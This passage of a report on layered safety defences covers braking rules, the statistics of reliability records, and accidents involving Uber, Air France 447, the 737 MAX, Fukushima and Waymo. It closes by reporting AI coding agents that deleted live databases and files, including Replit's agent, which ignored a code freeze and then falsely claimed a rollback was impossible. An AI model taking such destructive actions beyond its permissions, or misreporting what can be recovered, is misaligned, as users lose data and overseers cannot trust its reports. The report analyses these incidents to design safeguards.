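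The carmakers' trade association sued in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since February 2025. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* attributes the proposal to preliminary tests in which cars from model year 2025 could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. The 2029 deadline stands until the proposal becomes final. The group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the group's complaint that the government is meanwhile speeding up approval of driverless cars, which use the same kind of braking.

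The rule also covers false alarms, but only lightly. Its text, as reproduced by the compliance firm J. J. Keller, includes two false-activation tests, which would catch a braking system that reacts to almost anything but not one that stops for a shadow once in 10,000 miles. NHTSA is now asking the public for data on false braking and its dangers.

### Small violations as early warnings

Safety performance indicators can show that a model is wrong sooner than crashes do. Each indicator is a measurement with a limit, and the one-metre buffer around pedestrians, described earlier, is an example. A car's safety argument supports its critical claim, that the car will not hit pedestrians, with lesser claims, such as that it will keep a metre away from them. When the measurement passes the limit, the lesser claim is no longer credible and the critical one is in doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby note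 that UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, has extensive requirements for such indicators.

Close passes show a change in risk sooner than collisions do because they happen far more often. Suppose a fleet passes a million pedestrians a day, comes too close to one in 10,000 and hits one in 100 million. That makes about 100 close passes a day and one collision every 100 days. If a faulty update makes both 50% more common, the fleet will record about 150 close passes on the first day, well outside the ordinary variation of about 10 either way. Collisions will come every 67 days on average, and it would take years of collision records to be sure that anything had changed.

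Records from a whole fleet can also reveal errors that one car's records would miss. If a car only ever brakes gently, its records won't show that the braking rate in its domain model is wrong for wet roads. But among 10,000 cars, some will probably have to stop hard on any wet day, and the manufacturer can compare their deceleration with the model's prediction. It can then correct the model for every car in the fleet, including those that have never braked hard.

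The weakness of these indicators is that the car usually measures its own violations. If its perception software fails to detect a pedestrian, the car also fails to record that it passed her at half a metre, and the indicator looks better than it should. At least some indicators therefore need data from outside the car.

In October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation of about 2.4 million Teslas after reports of collisions in poor visibility. It closed that stage in March 2026. In *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA alleged that a runtime monitor, the software that should detect degraded visibility and warn the driver, failed to do so. Crashes are what Bloomfield and Rushby call a lagging indicator. A leading indicator might be the number of foggy drives on which the monitor gave no warning, found by comparing its warnings with weather records.

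Indicators also depend on the assumption that close passes and collisions have the same causes. If a manufacturer tunes its cars to keep farther from the pedestrians they detect, close passes will fall, but pedestrians the cars fail to detect will be in as much danger as before.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a layer has met *n* demands and never failed. If its chance of failure on each demand is *p*, and the demands are independent, the probability of a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is close to 3. At any higher failure rate, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time, so statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

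This is why, as stated earlier, a claimed failure rate of one in a million needs three million demands without a failure. In PARTS's study, equipped vehicles hit the vehicle ahead 115,223 times. If the brakes prevented 49.1% of such crashes, there would have been about 226,000 without them. Eight years of police reports from 16 states therefore represent less than a tenth of the real demands needed to support that claim, even if the brakes had worked every time.

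A single failure raises the requirement from 3 million demands to about 4.7 million. Bloomfield and Rushby call the number of tests needed after failures "astronomical", which seems too strong for one failure on its own. But engineers will want to fix the fault, and the old record will then be for the version of the system before the fix.

### When the record stops applying

Any software update that could affect the layer also restarts its record. Suppose a fleet produces 100,000 demands a month and its manufacturer updates the braking software every month. No version ever collects more than 100,000 demands, however many years the fleet has been driving. Even a perfect record then supports only a claim that the failure rate is below 3 in 100,000, which is 30 times higher than one in a million. To count the old record towards the new version, engineers have to show that the update cannot have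 made the layer worse, and for a learned component they usually can't.

One remedy is to leave the guard alone and update only the primary system. Hobbs and colleagues count this among the main benefits of separating the two, since nobody has to verify the guard again each time the primary system changes. That is right for a proof that holds whatever the primary system does, but not for an operating record, because a new primary system fails in different ways. Human drivers often hit the car ahead because they were looking elsewhere, and then the brake may have a clear view of an ordinary car. A self-driving system may hit something in plain view because it misread it, and the brake's sensors could misread it too. The 49% figure comes from brakes backing up human drivers, and Bloomfield and Rushby warn that human accidents are not necessarily good models for the failures of autonomous systems.

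A clean operating record is weaker evidence of reliability in new surroundings, and the difference is easy to calculate. A brake might have met three million demands without a failure, with one in 1,000 of those demands on ice. That is only 3,000 icy demands, so the record is consistent with a failure rate on ice of up to 1 in 1,000. If the manufacturer starts selling the car in a country where a tenth of all demands are on ice, the upper bound on the brake's overall failure rate there is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher than before, even though the car hasn't changed. If none of the three million demands had been on ice, the record would provide no evidence about ice.

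Aircraft makers face the same problem but extend their forecasts in stages. Because they start with confidence in the design, a record without failures can support a forecast about ten times as long as the record itself, as described earlier. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, 10,000 hours of testing support a forecast for a new aircraft's first 100,000 flying hours, when few copies are in service. If the first year passes without failures, that record supports a forecast for the second year, when the fleet is larger. They call this bootstrapping. The safety researcher Philip Koopman objects to using it without initial confidence in the design, as do Bloomfield and Rushby. A company that puts a learned driving system on the road and relies on accumulated miles alone lacks that initial confidence.

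Airlines also report incidents that harmed nobody, and regulators order repairs or, as with the Boeing 737 MAX, ground the fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even if it keeps operating in the meantime and some of the repairs are imperfect. Under the 3/*n* rule, however, each repair may reset *n* to zero. A car manufacturer that left known faults unrepaired to avoid this would have better statistics than one that repaired them, even though its cars would be more dangerous.

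## What accident investigations found

Operating records show how many times a layer failed but seldom why. Accident investigators reconstruct a single failure in enough detail to show what was wrong with a model and why no layer corrected it. The five cases here involve a test car, two types of airliner, a nuclear plant and a fleet of robotaxis.

### Tempe: a pedestrian with no history

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

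The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 110 metres away, and the car tracked her until it hit her. But the software kept changing her label and never settled on "pedestrian".

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
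| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its label and its past positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the label changed. A woman who had been crossing the road for several seconds therefore kept reappearing in the local model as a new, stationary object. The domain model was also wrong, because the designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

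Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly it could build up, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to reach. Within those limits, a car travelling at 44 mph needs about 41 metres to stop. At that speed it covers 41 metres in 2.1 seconds, so it had to start braking at least that long before the collision to avoid it. At that point the software was still predicting that a bicycle would stay in the next lane, and its model showed no sign of danger.

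When the software did recognise the emergency, with 1.2 seconds left, it withheld braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but no alarm alerted her when it began. After the delay, the car was designed to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer prevent it, so the car sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. It hit Herzberg at about 39 mph. Braking at 7 metres per second squared from the moment of recognition would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph, if the brakes had taken effect immediately.

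Volvo's factory emergency brake should have been the next layer, but Uber's system disabled it whenever the car drove itself. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake controller had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. These engineering problems were evidently solvable, because Uber made the Volvo brake available during automated driving after the crash.

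Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its brake prevented a collision in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph before impact in the other three. These results are probably too favourable, because the simulation assumed perfect sensors and the car was travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which the brake was meant to handle pedestrians. In the American crash records described earlier, such brakes prevented fewer than one in ten injury crashes with pedestrians and cyclists.

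The last layer was the operator. She looked down towards her phone 6 seconds before impact and looked up again about 1 second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften it, and named her distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for failing to plan for complacency. She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. According to Fortune (2019), Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one less than five months before the crash.

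Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is encouraging, but it was an easy test because the engineers had already studied the crash.

### Air France 447: a handover to an unprepared crew

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris fell from cruising height into the Atlantic within four and a half minutes, killing all 228 people on board. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the accident began when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed (pitot tubes), so the aircraft's computers received unreliable readings.

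The automation then responded correctly. The measured speeds no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls changed to a mode with fewer automatic protections. A monitor had detected that the model was no longer trustworthy, and control passed to the backup, which was two co-pilots, since the captain had left the cockpit to rest.

When Air France 447 lost reliable speed readings in level cruise, the pilots needed only to hold a suitable nose angle and engine power until usable readings returned, which happened within about a minute. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning that its wings no longer produced enough lift. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the investigators as blaming "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path". AVweb's *Air France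 Flight 447 Final Report* states that neither co-pilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and neither had trained to fly by hand at high altitude.

A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and the pilots never mentioned it. The warning became misleading when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then rejected the readings it used, and it stopped although the aircraft was still stalled. Lowering the nose, which was the right response, could raise the measured speed enough to start the warning again. The designers had sensibly prevented the warning from acting on implausible readings, but they had not expected such readings to be correct.

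The aircraft had three pitot probes and could tolerate the failure of one, but all three were the same type and flew through the same ice crystals, so in that weather they provided only one layer of defence. AVweb reports that the European regulator had studied earlier icing events, confirmed how serious the failure was, and decided not to make new probes mandatory. Airbus and Air France began replacing the probes anyway on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash.

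### Boeing 737 MAX: a protective function that crashed two aircraft

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and these tend to push its nose up when it is already high. Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate. If the angle between the wings and the oncoming air became too large during manual flight, MCAS moved the tailplane to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

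In October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with an angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The flight-control software MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, although the aircraft was climbing normally. The captain countered it more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, who countered it less strongly, and the aircraft dived into the sea. In March 2019, a false reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The two crashes killed 346 people.

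The local model was wrong because a single number was false, and comparing it with the other sensor's reading would have exposed the error. Boeing had accepted a single sensor because it did not classify an unwanted MCAS activation as catastrophic. That classification depended on the assumption that the pilots, acting as the backup, would recognise the problem, start to respond within about four seconds, and if necessary switch off the electric motor that moved the tailplane.

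In September 2019, the NTSB explained why this assumption was unsound. Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator with an unwanted MCAS activation, but without the sensor failure that would cause one. In the real flights, the false reading also set off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude, so the crews had to deal with several apparent emergencies at once. The manuals Boeing gave to airlines did not describe MCAS. An alert that the two sensors disagreed should have been standard, but a software error meant it worked only on aircraft with an optional display.

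Two layers of defence therefore depended on the same assumption about pilots, which was the reason both for trusting the crew as a backup and for giving a powerful guard such weak sensing.

The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, when a third pilot happened to be in the cockpit. That crew switched off the tailplane motor and landed safely, but they left the stall warning and the switches they had used out of their fault report. The pilots of the Ethiopian flight also used the switches, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the tailplane's manual wheel. When electric power returned to the motor, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The recovery that Boeing relied on had its own recoverable set, meaning that it worked only if the crew started early enough, and nobody had told the pilots about this limit.

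Boeing made a modest correction to MCAS, which now compares both sensors and shuts itself off if they differ by more than a few degrees. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column.

### Fukushima: one estimate beneath every layer

When a magnitude 9 earthquake struck Japan on 11 March 2011, the three reactors running at the Fukushima Daiichi plant shut down automatically. The earthquake also cut the plant off from the power grid, and the emergency diesel generators started. These first layers of defence worked as intended. But a reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, about 1% of full power several hours later, and pumps have to remove it.

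About 50 minutes after the earthquake, a tsunami 14 to 15 metres high arrived. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had designed its defences for a tsunami of at most about 6 metres. The main buildings stood 10 metres above the sea, which seemed high enough, so most of the generators, the electrical switchboards and many of the batteries were in basements or on low floors. The plant lost the use of 12 of its 13 diesel generators. Fuel melted in all three reactors.

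These nominally separate layers were all safe only if the water stayed below 10 metres. Two air-cooled generators in a different building survived the wave but could not supply power because water had flooded their switchboards. The generator that kept working was also air-cooled, but it stood on higher ground and its switchboard stayed dry. It kept two further reactors cool.

The isolation condenser, a backup in Unit 1 that needed no pumps, cooled steam in a tank of water and let the condensed water run back into the reactor by gravity. Its designers made the valves close automatically if their control circuits lost power, because a lost signal could mean a burst pipe, and closing the valves was the safe response to one. When the flood cut the power, the valves shut, which was dangerous because the reactor still needed cooling. The indicator lights also failed, and for hours the managers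 directing the response believed that the condenser was working.

TEPCO already had a better estimate. In 2008, its engineers had calculated that a large earthquake off that coast could send water up to 15.7 metres high onto the site. The company asked a professional society to review the method and built nothing in the meantime. An independent commission set up by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that TEPCO and its regulators could and should have foreseen and prevented the accident.

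### San Francisco: hundreds of cars asking for help

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. The evidence about Waymo's robotaxis that day comes mainly from the company and the city, which disagree on some points.

The cars' model of the road was largely right. Waymo programs them to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But a car sometimes sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it could go, and it waited at the junction for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early on, when it had few cars.

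In the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission, traffic lights began to fail around noon but caused the cars little trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above normal and answers slowed down. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some of which Waymo notes were caused by ordinary congestion. In over 96% of those stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the cars in the rest, and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority counts at least 63 retrievals. The authority also describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which seems to confuse stops with cars.

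Waiting was a safe state for the car, but it could put other people in the city at risk. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance delayed by 40 minutes, firefighters who were blocked, and a public transport vehicle held up for 41 minutes. The city identified 42 incidents with driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and says its staff were too busy to record them all. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., when Waymo had stopped taking passengers but its cars still had to get off the streets.

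The city had one more layer, a Waymo hotline for emergency services. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said the surge in the cars' requests had also delayed answers on the hotline. The same surge therefore caused both the layer for keeping cars moving and the layer for removing stuck cars to fail.

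### Why a shared backup runs out

A backup shared by a whole fleet can seem reliable until many cars need it at once. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars. If each car needs one minute of help every two hours, about 25 cars need help at any moment, usually between about 15 and 35, so 70 assistants can nearly always answer immediately.

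If a power cut makes 800 of those cars request help once for every five minutes of driving, the company needs about 150 assistants. With only 70, each of the 800 cars would wait about nine minutes for every five it drove. The request rates are invented, but any fleet staffed on the assumption that cars need help independently of one another has the same weakness. Its records from normal days won't reveal the problem, because they will show prompt answers.

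Doubling the staff would cut the wait to about half a minute, but the extra people would normally have nothing to do. Reducing the requests is cheaper, and 70 assistants could keep up if the cars sent a quarter as many. Waymo chose roughly this remedy. It can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests, and an internal alert shows when requests about dark signals surge. Cars at dark junctions then rely more on their own model, which has to be as good as Waymo believes.

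More staff would not help cars that had lost contact altogether. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the blackout also knocked out mobile networks. In its filing, Waymo blames the backlog, but an earthquake could cause both a backlog and a loss of contact. Philip Koopman, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), argued that regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. In Fortune (2025), he called the blackout an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, which fits the evidence well.

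Regulators have acted on parts of the problem. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules that require companies to answer emergency services within 30 seconds. When officials close off an emergency zone, companies have two minutes to order their cars out of it. These targets are useful, but a company that meets them every day could still miss them in the next blackout.

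The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved an expansion of Waymo's service in August, after staff asked how Waymo would protect riders during major disruptions. San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the blackout. The staff ruled the objection out of order, partly because road safety is the DMV's responsibility.

### People as the backup

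Four of the five cases relied on people to step in quickly, and those people had different problems. The Tempe operator wasn't watching the road. The Air France pilots were at the controls but did not understand what was happening. The Lion Air captain countered the nose-down motion without identifying its cause. Waymo's assistants may have answered every question correctly, but too late.

Attention is the hardest of these to fix, because the supervisor of a reliable machine has little to do. The Tempe operator, who was the car's backup, spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down at the centre console. Cameras that track a driver's eyes can help with attention, but they can't provide the understanding that the Air France crew lacked. Practice can build that understanding, but automation reduces practice, and pilots who never fly by hand at high altitude on normal flights have to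 do it for the first time in an emergency.

Remote assistants have time to think only if the car can wait safely, and even then they can be wrong. In January 2026, a Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped near a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The primary system had correctly flagged the bus for checking, but the NTSB found that the assistant, who was the backup, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

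The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* cites the Austin incident as a reason to doubt companies' claims that their cars can reject bad advice. It also criticises signal delays, which the companies put at about 100 to 500 milliseconds each way. Such delays would matter a great deal for a car driven remotely, but for a stopped car awaiting advice, half a second is trivial compared with the queue in San Francisco. More seriously, all seven companies the office questioned refused to disclose how often their cars need help, so outsiders cannot estimate how large a surge in requests the remote staff could handle.

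### Faults that recur

The table sets out the mistaken assumption in each case and the layer that could have made up for it.

| Case | Mistaken assumption | Layer that should have caught it | Why it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | People cross only at crosswalks, and a relabelled object has no past | Factory emergency brake, then the operator | Uber had disabled the brake; the operator was looking down |
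| Air France 447 | Pilots can take over at high altitude without specific training | The crew | They did not recognise the stall |
| 737 MAX | One sensor is enough, because pilots will correct any error within seconds | A comparison of the two sensors, then the crew | MCAS did not compare them; several alarms confused the crews |
| Fukushima | No tsunami will exceed about 6 metres | Backup power and cooling | The same water disabled them |
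| San Francisco | Requests for help will arrive a few at a time | Remote assistants, then the emergency hotline | The surge overwhelmed both |

In three of the cases, the decisive mistake was about the people who served as the backup. The Airbus computers correctly detected that the airspeed was unreliable, and Waymo's cars were mostly right about dark traffic lights. Boeing's sensor was wrong, but two crews died because Boeing had misjudged how pilots would respond. A proof or monitor that covered only the outside world would have missed these errors. Designers also need a model of the people in the system, and evidence that the model is right.

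Protective features also caused harm in every case. MCAS is the clearest example, but Uber's one-second delay, the silenced stall warning, the condenser's valves and Waymo's confirmation checks were also precautions. Each was reasonable for the problem its designers had in mind. Uber delayed its guard because it feared false alarms, and MCAS did harm by acting on one immediately. Boeing's later design handles false alarms better by checking the evidence against a second source and limiting how much the guard can do if it is still wrong. This still needs care because the sources can fail together, as the A330's three probes did when they all iced up.

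Layers of defence can fail together for different reasons. At Fukushima, the layers shared a physical weakness. In Boeing's design, they depended on the same assumption about pilots. In San Francisco, they needed the same people at the same time. The Eckhardt–Lee model, in which some situations are hard for every layer, describes the Fukushima flood well. It describes the San Francisco queue less well, because the difficulty came from the number of requests and no single request was hard.

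In four of the cases, someone had seen the weakness beforehand. Regulators knew about the pitot probes, TEPCO had its 2008 calculation, and a Lion Air crew had survived the fault the day before. In June 2025, San Francisco's dispatchers had called Waymo's hotline five times during another emergency, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. Safety engineers ask for leading indicators like these. Each warning reached someone who could have done more, so acting on such indicators is evidently harder than collecting them.

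### What accident reports leave out

An accident report can disprove a claim about a safety layer. The Lion Air crash, for example, showed that not every crew would correct MCAS in time. But these reports can't show how often layers fail, because investigators write them mainly after layers have failed. If one backup fails in 10 of 10,000 emergencies and another fails in 5 of 20, the first will appear in twice as many accident reports, although its failure rate is 250 times lower.

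It is easy to overlook that a safety layer worked, even when the event is recorded. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's self-driving test cars. In one of them, the operator took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. That counts as a crash, but the human backup may have prevented a much worse one. The event would not be on the list if she had also missed the parked car.

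The same bias affects the causes that investigators identify. The Tempe operator's glances away from the road were a cause of that crash, but to find out how much such glances raise the risk in general, engineers would need to know how often operators looked away on trips that ended safely. Companies hold most of that information. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo declined to give even its count of stalled cars, citing trade secrets. Waymo released the figure three weeks later.

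Investigators can also study cases in which the same fault did not end in disaster. For Air France 447, the French investigators examined more than a dozen earlier flights on which similar Airbus aircraft had lost reliable airspeed readings at cruising altitude. All the crews had kept control, so a crew untrained for this fault was a weak backup but far from a useless one. These flights aren't a random sample, though, because they include only events that somebody reported.

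Fukushima allows a better comparison because the tsunami struck several nuclear plants on the same afternoon. The Onagawa plant was closer to the epicentre than Fukushima Daiichi, and the wave that hit it was about 13 metres high. It was built on ground nearly 15 metres above the sea, and its reactors shut down and cooled safely. At Fukushima Daini, 12 kilometres south of Daiichi, the flood disabled most of the cooling pumps, but one external power line still worked. Workers laid about nine kilometres of temporary cable by hand and restored cooling to all four reactors within days.

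## Layered safeguards in general-purpose AI

The makers of a car know in advance that it must not hit people, and the makers of a reactor know that it must not overheat. A large language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word, has no fixed job that would settle in advance what it must not do. Developers also turn these models into agents by letting them run commands, edit files and operate other software, and a command that is harmless in one place can be disastrous in another. Deleting every record is a normal way to reset a test database, but in a company's live database it destroys the customer list.

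Bloomfield and Rushby see this missing context as a basic obstacle. Developers of a general-purpose model don't know where people will use it, so they can't list the hazards or decide what a guard should check. They can guard only very general properties, such as obeying the law, and only weakly. This is less of a problem once an agent has a particular job. Anyone who deploys a coding agent can specify that it must not destroy live data and build a guard for that.

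### Does a language model have a world model?

A self-driving car may build a wrong model of the road. Bloomfield and Rushby argued in 2024 that language models are worse off because they have "no world model at all" and are therefore completely unpredictable. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they allow that implicit models may emerge from statistical patterns in the training text, which would help explain why language models do so much more than their training objective suggests. But they expect implicit models to be unpredictable too, with flaws that nobody can fix unless the system also has a world model that engineers can check.

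There is good evidence that implicit models exist. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) cites Othello-GPT, a small language model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could work out from its internal activity which pieces were on which squares. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) mentions similar findings about geographical coordinates and some basic physical concepts.

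*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that does well enough on a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an outsider can extract this model from the agent's choices. Suppose an action sometimes works, and the agent must choose whether to aim for at most 60 successes in 100 tries or for more than 60. To choose well, the agent must in effect know how often the action works. The outsider can vary the number 60 until the agent's choice changes, and the number at which it changes gives the agent's estimate. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to environments that are partly hidden and partly random. It also shows that less general agents contain enough information to recover a model.

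Other experiments show how poor an implicit model can be. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), a model predicted the paths of planets accurately, but its predictions of the forces on them followed a nonsensical law instead of Newton's. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on New York taxi routes. It nearly always gave legal turns, but the map implied by its answers contained streets that don't exist, and it performed worse when it had to take detours.

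The claim of "no world model at all" is therefore too strong, but a narrower version of Bloomfield and Rushby's concern still holds. A language model's implicit model can predict well in familiar situations but fail when something unusual happens. The theorem doesn't exclude this, because an agent that achieves most of its goals can still be wrong about the database it is about to change. Engineers also can't easily read the implicit model to check it against measurements, the way ModelPlex checks a car's equations of motion.

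One remedy is to make the predictions explicit. *From Word to World* (2025) tested language models trained to predict how a text-based environment would respond to each action. With enough suitable training data, the models kept track of the environment over long sequences and helped agents make safer decisions. As with the robot arms described earlier, the benefit depended on whether the training data covered the relevant situations.

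### The Replit case

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, whose service lets people create software by describing it in ordinary language. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which barred the agent from changing anything, and his instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters. After nine days of work, the agent nevertheless deleted the app's live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the app was a demonstration but the data were real.

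When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had run a database command without permission because it "panicked" on seeing that the database "appeared empty". The command, "db:push", typically changes a database's structure to match the program's code, which can delete data. The agent's explanation is weak evidence of what happened inside it, since a language model can give a plausible but false explanation of its own mistake. But SaaStr's account also mentions database queries that came back empty, so it is credible that the agent wrongly believed the database was empty.

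That belief was an error in the agent's local model, and it mattered most for the deletion, because the command would have destroyed nothing if the database had been empty. The obvious missing check was to count the records before running the command. An independent count, from the latest backup or the app's own pages, would have been more reliable than another database query. The agent had just queried the database and concluded that it was empty, so a second query by the same route might have returned the same wrong answer.

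A permission limit would have been better still, because it works whatever the agent believes. Replit then used one database for previews, testing and the live app, so an agent doing development work could reach the live records. If the agent's password had opened only a separate test database, the same false belief would have led to the loss of test data only. The code freeze was just an instruction to the agent, and nothing outside the agent enforced it.

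The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that the database could not be rolled back to an earlier version. He tried a rollback anyway and recovered the data. TechTarget quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, as saying that the agent lacked access to the right internal documents. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data, so users need a way to check whether recovery is possible and start it without relying on the agent that caused the damage. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he would now challenge an agent's claim that a rollback was impossible.

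Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, improving its restore function and giving the agent access to the documentation. It also began work on a mode in which the agent can discuss plans but not change anything. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a code freeze.

The separation can also fail if someone misconfigures an app. Replit's current documentation explains how users can check whether they have added another database connection themselves. It also suggests comparing the newest rows in the production database with what the live app shows, which is a runtime check on the user's own world model.

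### Monitors, guards and backups for software agents

The Replit deletion involved several of the jobs that safety layers do in physical machines. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) assigns similar controls to each stage of an agent's work. Software should filter what the agent reads, check its plans against constraints, limit what its actions can reach, look for anomalies afterwards, and keep a tamper-evident log throughout.

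The first safeguard is to check an action's preconditions before it runs, and some of these checks are easy. Antipov reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (2026) that Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database in July 2026 after mistaking it for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data. An automatic check could have compared the database's address with a list of test databases before allowing the command.

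It is harder to know which assumptions to check. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes an agent that mishandled junctions, which are links that make a folder elsewhere on the computer appear to be inside the current one. A check that the agent was working in the right folder would probably have missed the error.

Toolmakers can build precondition checks into their tools so that the checks don't depend on the agent's judgement. Prisma, which makes database software, says that its version 8 has no reset command and verifies every step of a change to a database's structure. Leaving out a command prevents an agent from misusing it, as long as the agent has no other way to get the same result.

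Next, software can compare what an action was supposed to do with what it did. Shortly after the Replit deletion, Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, destroyed files belonging to a user, Anurag Gupta. The AI Incident Database attributes the loss to a misinterpreted sequence of commands. According to Gupta's analysis, the agent tried to create a folder and failed, but carried on as if the folder existed and moved his files there one at a time. Because the folder didn't exist, Windows renamed each file to the folder's name, and each one overwrote the last. If the agent had checked for the folder after the first command, it would have discovered the error before any file was lost.

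Comparing predicted and actual results is easier for a software agent than for a car. A car's monitor needs a statistical threshold to distinguish noise from the effect of a wet road when the speed is slightly different from the prediction. A software agent's prediction that a folder exists is either right or wrong, so a single failed prediction can be enough reason to stop the agent.

Trial runs let software compare a command's expected and actual effects before any harm is permanent. Most databases can carry out many kinds of change as a transaction, which becomes permanent only when the software confirms it. If an agent predicts that a command will remove 40 duplicate records and the database reports that it removed 1,206, the guard can cancel the transaction and the records remain. An agent can also test a command on a copy, but the copy has to resemble the live system, because a command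 that works on ten test records may fail on a million real ones.

A person can approve risky actions in advance, but only a few of them. If an agent runs 500 commands a day and a person spends 20 seconds on each, the approvals take nearly three hours, and the person will probably soon stop reading them carefully. It makes more sense to reserve approval for actions that delete data, spend money or send information outside the company. The person also needs facts that don't come from the agent. A request to "reset the empty test database" sounds harmless even if the agent is wrong about the database, and the approver can catch the mistake only if the screen also shows the database's real name and record count.

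A harmful command may finish before anyone has time to step in. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) describes an agent that deleted three months of customer data at the company PocketOS in nine seconds. At that speed, only a backup made beforehand and kept out of the agent's reach can help. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) summarises a case in which Claude Code ran destructive commands during a server migration and deleted a website's live systems and their backups. The backups failed for the same reason as the systems they protected, much as the generators at Fukushima flooded along with the rest of the plant.

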